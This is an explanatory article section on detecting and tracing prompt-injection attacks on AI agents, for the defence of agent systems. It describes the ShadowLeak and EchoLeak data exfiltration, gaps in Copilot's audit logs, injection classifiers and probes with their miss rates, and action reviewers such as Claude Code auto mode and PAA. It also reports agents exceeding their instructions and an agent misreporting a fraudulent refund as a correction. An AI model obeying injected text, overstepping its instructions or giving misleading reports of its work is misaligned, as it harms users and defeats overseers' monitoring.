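| Assistant's activity | The worker's account, the time, and the emails and files the assistant opened | Which of those texts the model acted on |
| Tool calls | A search for the invoice and an outgoing message, with its recipient | Whose instruction led to each call |
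| Mail server | A delivered message from the worker's account | That the worker didn't ask for it |
| Company network | Encrypted traffic to the assistant's provider | The content of that traffic, and whatever the provider's servers did next |

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot creates an audit record for each exchange. The record includes the user, the time, the application and an identifier for each prompt and answer. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with a yes-or-no field for each showing whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection there. The field is only as accurate as that software. None of the documented fields links a passage in an email to a later action, so if Copilot had read twelve emails, for example, an investigator would have to work out which one led to the action.

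Microsoft says administrators can view the text of prompts and answers in a separate tool. But the injected text may not appear in either, so a company needs the model's complete input to find it. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises extensive logging, up to the model's full input and output, along with tool use. The centre also recommends live monitoring of failed tool calls, because they can mean an attacker is still refining an attack. This monitoring could expose the practice attempts, though the invoice attack itself causes no failed call.

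Keeping fuller records can create legal and security risks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that they could cause problems in legal proceedings, since the other side might demand every file Copilot had opened. Saved inputs also contain copies of private emails, which makes the log worth stealing.

### ShadowLeak: data that left from the provider's servers

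A company can log only what passes through systems it controls. ShadowLeak was a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's connected Gmail inbox. The security company Radware (2025) found the vulnerability and showed that an outsider could make the agent extract sensitive data from the mailbox by sending an email with hidden instructions. The agent had to read the email for the attack to work, but the user didn't have to open it.

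In EchoLeak, displaying the answer in the user's chat window triggered the request that carried the data. In ShadowLeak, the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data from there. The outgoing data never crossed the customer's network, so a firewall or traffic monitor there had nothing to inspect. Radware says the attack left no network-level evidence and was nearly impossible for a business customer to detect.

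Like Microsoft in EchoLeak, OpenAI handled every step of the attack, so it was much better placed than its customers to notice it. Customers in this situation depend on the provider to keep records of those steps, examine them and share what it finds.

### The missing Copilot audit entries

A log can also be wrong. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot's log entries were unreliable while trying to produce some for a product test. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. This happened when the user asked for an answer without a link to the source, and sometimes by chance.

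Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. The company rated the fault "important" but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury had already shown the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so customers' logs may have been incomplete for at least a year. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros made a similar request and found the files in the audit record.

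The fault could occur without an attacker, but it also makes attacks harder to investigate, because a company searching its logs from that period can't take a missing entry as proof that Copilot didn't access a file. EchoLeak existed at the same time as this fault, and its injected text made Copilot omit the email from its citations. Korman tested files rather than emails, so it is unclear whether the email would have been missing from the log too.

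The monitoring company Datadog found other logging gaps in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Before 29 August 2025, someone with editing rights could make certain changes to an agent without creating an audit record. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four events Datadog had reported, but in later tests two of them were logged only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft could not reproduce the problem.

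### How long attacks go unnoticed

Very few attacks have a documented time from compromise to discovery. Cline's altered release comes closest, because the company withdrew it after about eight hours. But that period starts at the release, and the injection that exposed the publishing credential happened earlier.

The better-documented dates show how long a known flaw stayed open. Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September, eleven weeks after the report. Because Radware carried out the attack itself and knew about it from the start, these dates don't show how long a victim would have taken to notice.

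Even a large collection of discovery times would probably understate the gap between attack and discovery, because it would leave out every attack that nobody has noticed yet.

### Classifiers on incoming text

A program that checks text or actions as they occur could reduce the delay in detection to seconds. The earliest it can check a tool's result is when the tool returns it, before the software adds it to the context window. A text classifier scores the result, and the software flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

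In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model. Liu then planted injections, ran the same calls again and labeled any changed result as injected. The tasks came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third set, BIPIA, consisted of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

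The next table shows six of the classifiers. The false alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold. To measure misses, Liu adjusted the threshold so that exactly 1% of the harmless texts in each set raised an alarm.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Missed, AgentDojo | Missed, τ-bench | Missed, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
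| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 0.0% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |

A buyer who chose by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack on AgentDojo. The difference is explained by PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the instructions didn't help when the surrounding text looked different. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of these attacks, but it did include other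 instructions planted in documents and tool results.

False alarms can be hard to predict from the text. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, because one flagged result is enough to stop a task. The format of the text also affects the false alarm rate. When Liu removed the field names from tool results, leaving only the values, PIGuard's rate on one set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

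Most classifiers also missed injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, none caught more than 39% of these in BIPIA. Because a classifier normally can't compare the incoming text with the user's request, Liu also gave two general-purpose models both the request and the tool result. These models missed 22% to 46% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, more than the best classifiers did, but Liu used small models and only one wording of the question.

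All these attacks came from published collections, and detectors of every kind do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Probes of the model's internal state

A probe checks for an attack slightly later, while the model is processing the text. It takes the model's hidden states as input and again outputs a score. The model's provider can run a probe with little extra compute because the model computes those states anyway.

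*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared a probe with a general-purpose model acting as a judge, using about 10,000 prompts, some harmless and some with indirect injections. With false alarms at 3.5%, the probe missed 31.8% of the injections and the judge missed 54.0%. The judge's results varied widely with the wording of its instructions. With one version, it caught 11% of the injections with 1.4% false alarms, and with another, it caught 93% with 18.9%. With the second version, it also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in the BIPIA benchmark, which would make it useless for an inbox.

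The probes by Dong and colleagues have high AUROC scores, but these can't be compared with Fomin's miss rates. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.897 for GPT-5.5 as a judge, but at a threshold with 1% false alarms, it caught only 8.4% of attacks.

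Some detectors use the model's attention instead. One of these, AlignSentinel, separates instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't. Liu describes AlignSentinel but did not test it.

### Review of each action before it runs

A reviewer that waits until the model has written a tool call can judge the attack by the action the model is about to take. If the user asked for a summary, sending an invoice to an unfamiliar address looks wrong, even if the email that prompted it looked innocent.

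Claude Code's auto mode includes a reviewer of this kind, which decides whether to allow or block an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results so that injected text can't reach the reviewer directly, and it removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

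| Anthropic's test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases of an overeager agent with no attacker, so it does not measure how often prompt injection is missed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. It found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because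 auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review.

The audit study *Blocking at the Boundary*, from October 2026, instead shows the reviewer the whole recorded history, including tool results. In one of its attacks, an agent processes refunds for a shop, and a tool result falsely indicates that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and issues another refund of $3,612.59. The agent's report mentions the payment as a correction. To a reviewer that saw only the tool calls, the payment would look like a routine refund.

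The study's own reviewer, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), breaks each pending action into parts such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, it identifies which text supplied the value and which text led the agent to choose it. Agents normally copy amounts from tool results, but if an agent decides to pay a second time because a tool result states that the money never arrived, PAA checks whether the user's task allows a tool result to determine that decision. Ordinary code then verifies that every passage PAA quotes appears in the history.

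The researchers tested this on 3,112 actions by Claude Code and Codex, 1,140 of which advanced an attack. They compared it with earlier reviewers, including ARGUS, which requires trusted support for each action.

| Reviewer and the model it uses | Agent | Attack actions missed | Other actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 13.9% | 6.0% |
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 14.0% | 7.7% |
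| PAA, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | Codex | 32.1% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 52.7% | 15.8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to ARGUS, which can't review final messages and so lets them all through. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, it missed only 24.6% and 22.2%, but it wrongly blocked 48.1% and 20.0%. A cruder rule that blocked every action drawing on text an attacker could have written would have stopped at least 84% of the actions that should have passed, because agents use outside text for nearly everything they do.

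The test set contained only attacks that had already succeeded against the agent, and none targeted the reviewer, which could also be misled because it reads the attacker's text. Performance also varied by type of task. In code review, the new method missed 22% to 67% of attack actions, often because it didn't connect a misleading final message with a report the attack had corrupted earlier.

### Tracing an action back to its source

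If the assistant has already sent the invoice, an investigator starts from the outgoing email and works backwards. If the complete inputs were saved, the investigator can rerun the assistant in a copy of the mailbox, leaving out a different one of the twelve emails each time. If the assistant stops sending the invoice only when the stranger's email is missing, that email is the likely cause. Each version needs several runs, and the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime.

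*Blocking at the Boundary* required similar tracing to label its test set. For each attack, the researchers had the injected text, a clean run of the same task, the attacked run and everything that happened afterwards. Each label showed whether an action depended on the injected text and advanced the attack. Models proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them, but no independent group checked the results, so there is no measured rate of misses or false attributions.

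Investigators of real attacks usually have neither the clean run nor the injected text. They may also have to trace the attack back through several steps. Of the 479 attacks in the study, 417 (87%) took at least three steps to reach their goal, passing through files, the agent's memory or work it had delegated. So the text the agent read just before the harmful action may be a note it wrote itself.

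A company could do some of this work in advance by storing the passages that PAA quotes for each action. This would give it a record of the suspected link between text and action, which Copilot's documented audit fields don't include. The link would still be a model's judgement, because the code can confirm that the passage exists but not that it caused the action.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

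Detector tests usually contain a much higher share of attacks than a real inbox does. Suppose a company's assistants read 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. That performance would be better than nearly all the results above.

- Hostile documents caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless documents flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
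- Total alerts: 99 + 9,999 = 10,098

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about one in 102. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take one person about 840 hours, and that person will probably spend less time on each alert after the first hundred false alarms.

More generally, if a share b of documents is hostile, the detector catches a share t of them and it flags a share f of harmless documents, then the share of alerts that are real is

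bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate (f) matters much more than the catch rate (t). Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% adds one real alert. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alerts, and about one in eleven of the remaining alerts is real.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. The agents in *Blocking at the Boundary* made about 25 tool calls per run. If each call's result had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of harmless runs would have at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22).

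### Blocking or alerting

A detector that blocks suspected attacks can prevent damage, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that a detector with acceptable overall scores may still be unsuitable for blocking, because frequent interruptions also erode users' trust in it. A detector that only sends an alert doesn't interrupt work, but the invoice may be gone before anyone reads the alert. When an attack takes effect within seconds, such an alert mainly helps people discover it sooner and limit later damage.

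Software can also allow clearly harmless inputs, block clear attacks and send uncertain ones to a stronger reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this on 47,611 examples, with three fast detectors and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send over 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and it still wrongly flagged 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. The reviewer took almost four seconds per input, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the two fastest detectors.

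These results are probably worse than a well-tuned system would achieve. The researchers had set the reviewer to avoid missing attacks, almost regardless of how many false alarms it raised, and it had flagged 98.6% of harmless examples in an earlier calibration test. Attacks also made up 88% of the final test, a far higher share than in normal use. But the experiment shows that sending uncertain cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell attacks from harmless text.

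Anthropic uses both responses in auto mode. When the input probe flags a tool result, the software adds a warning for the agent and lets it continue, so a false alarm does little harm. When the action reviewer flags an action, the software blocks it and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the software stops and asks the user. A single false block therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the task. An email assistant could similarly hold back only the outgoing invoice and still deliver the summary.

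### Whether detection can be good enough

Some developers think detection is already good enough for agents to work without constant approval. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu also says that auto mode handles the main risks far better than the average human reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* supports the comparison with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

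The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is large. It is good evidence against relying on a stream of approval requests. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because the researchers inserted the commands directly rather than manipulating an agent into writing them.

An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and no injection succeeded. But Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August 2026 a researcher named Rehberger published an attack that was not among those scenarios. It succeeded in three or four of five runs in each configuration.

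The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assumes that some injections will succeed, so it wants organisations to manage the risk through design and operation instead of relying on a product to remove it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Liu reaches a similar view from the detector tests and recommends combining detectors with designs that keep untrusted data away from planning.

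How much detection is enough depends largely on how much harm one missed attack can do. A user can usually undo a coding agent's bad edit in a project with version control, so a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions may reasonably replace hundreds of approval requests. The office worker can't recall the invoice once the stranger has opened it. For an action like that, even the 5.7% miss rate of Anthropic's reviewer on synthetic data theft attempts is high. Limiting who can receive the company's files would protect the worker even if no detector noticed the email.
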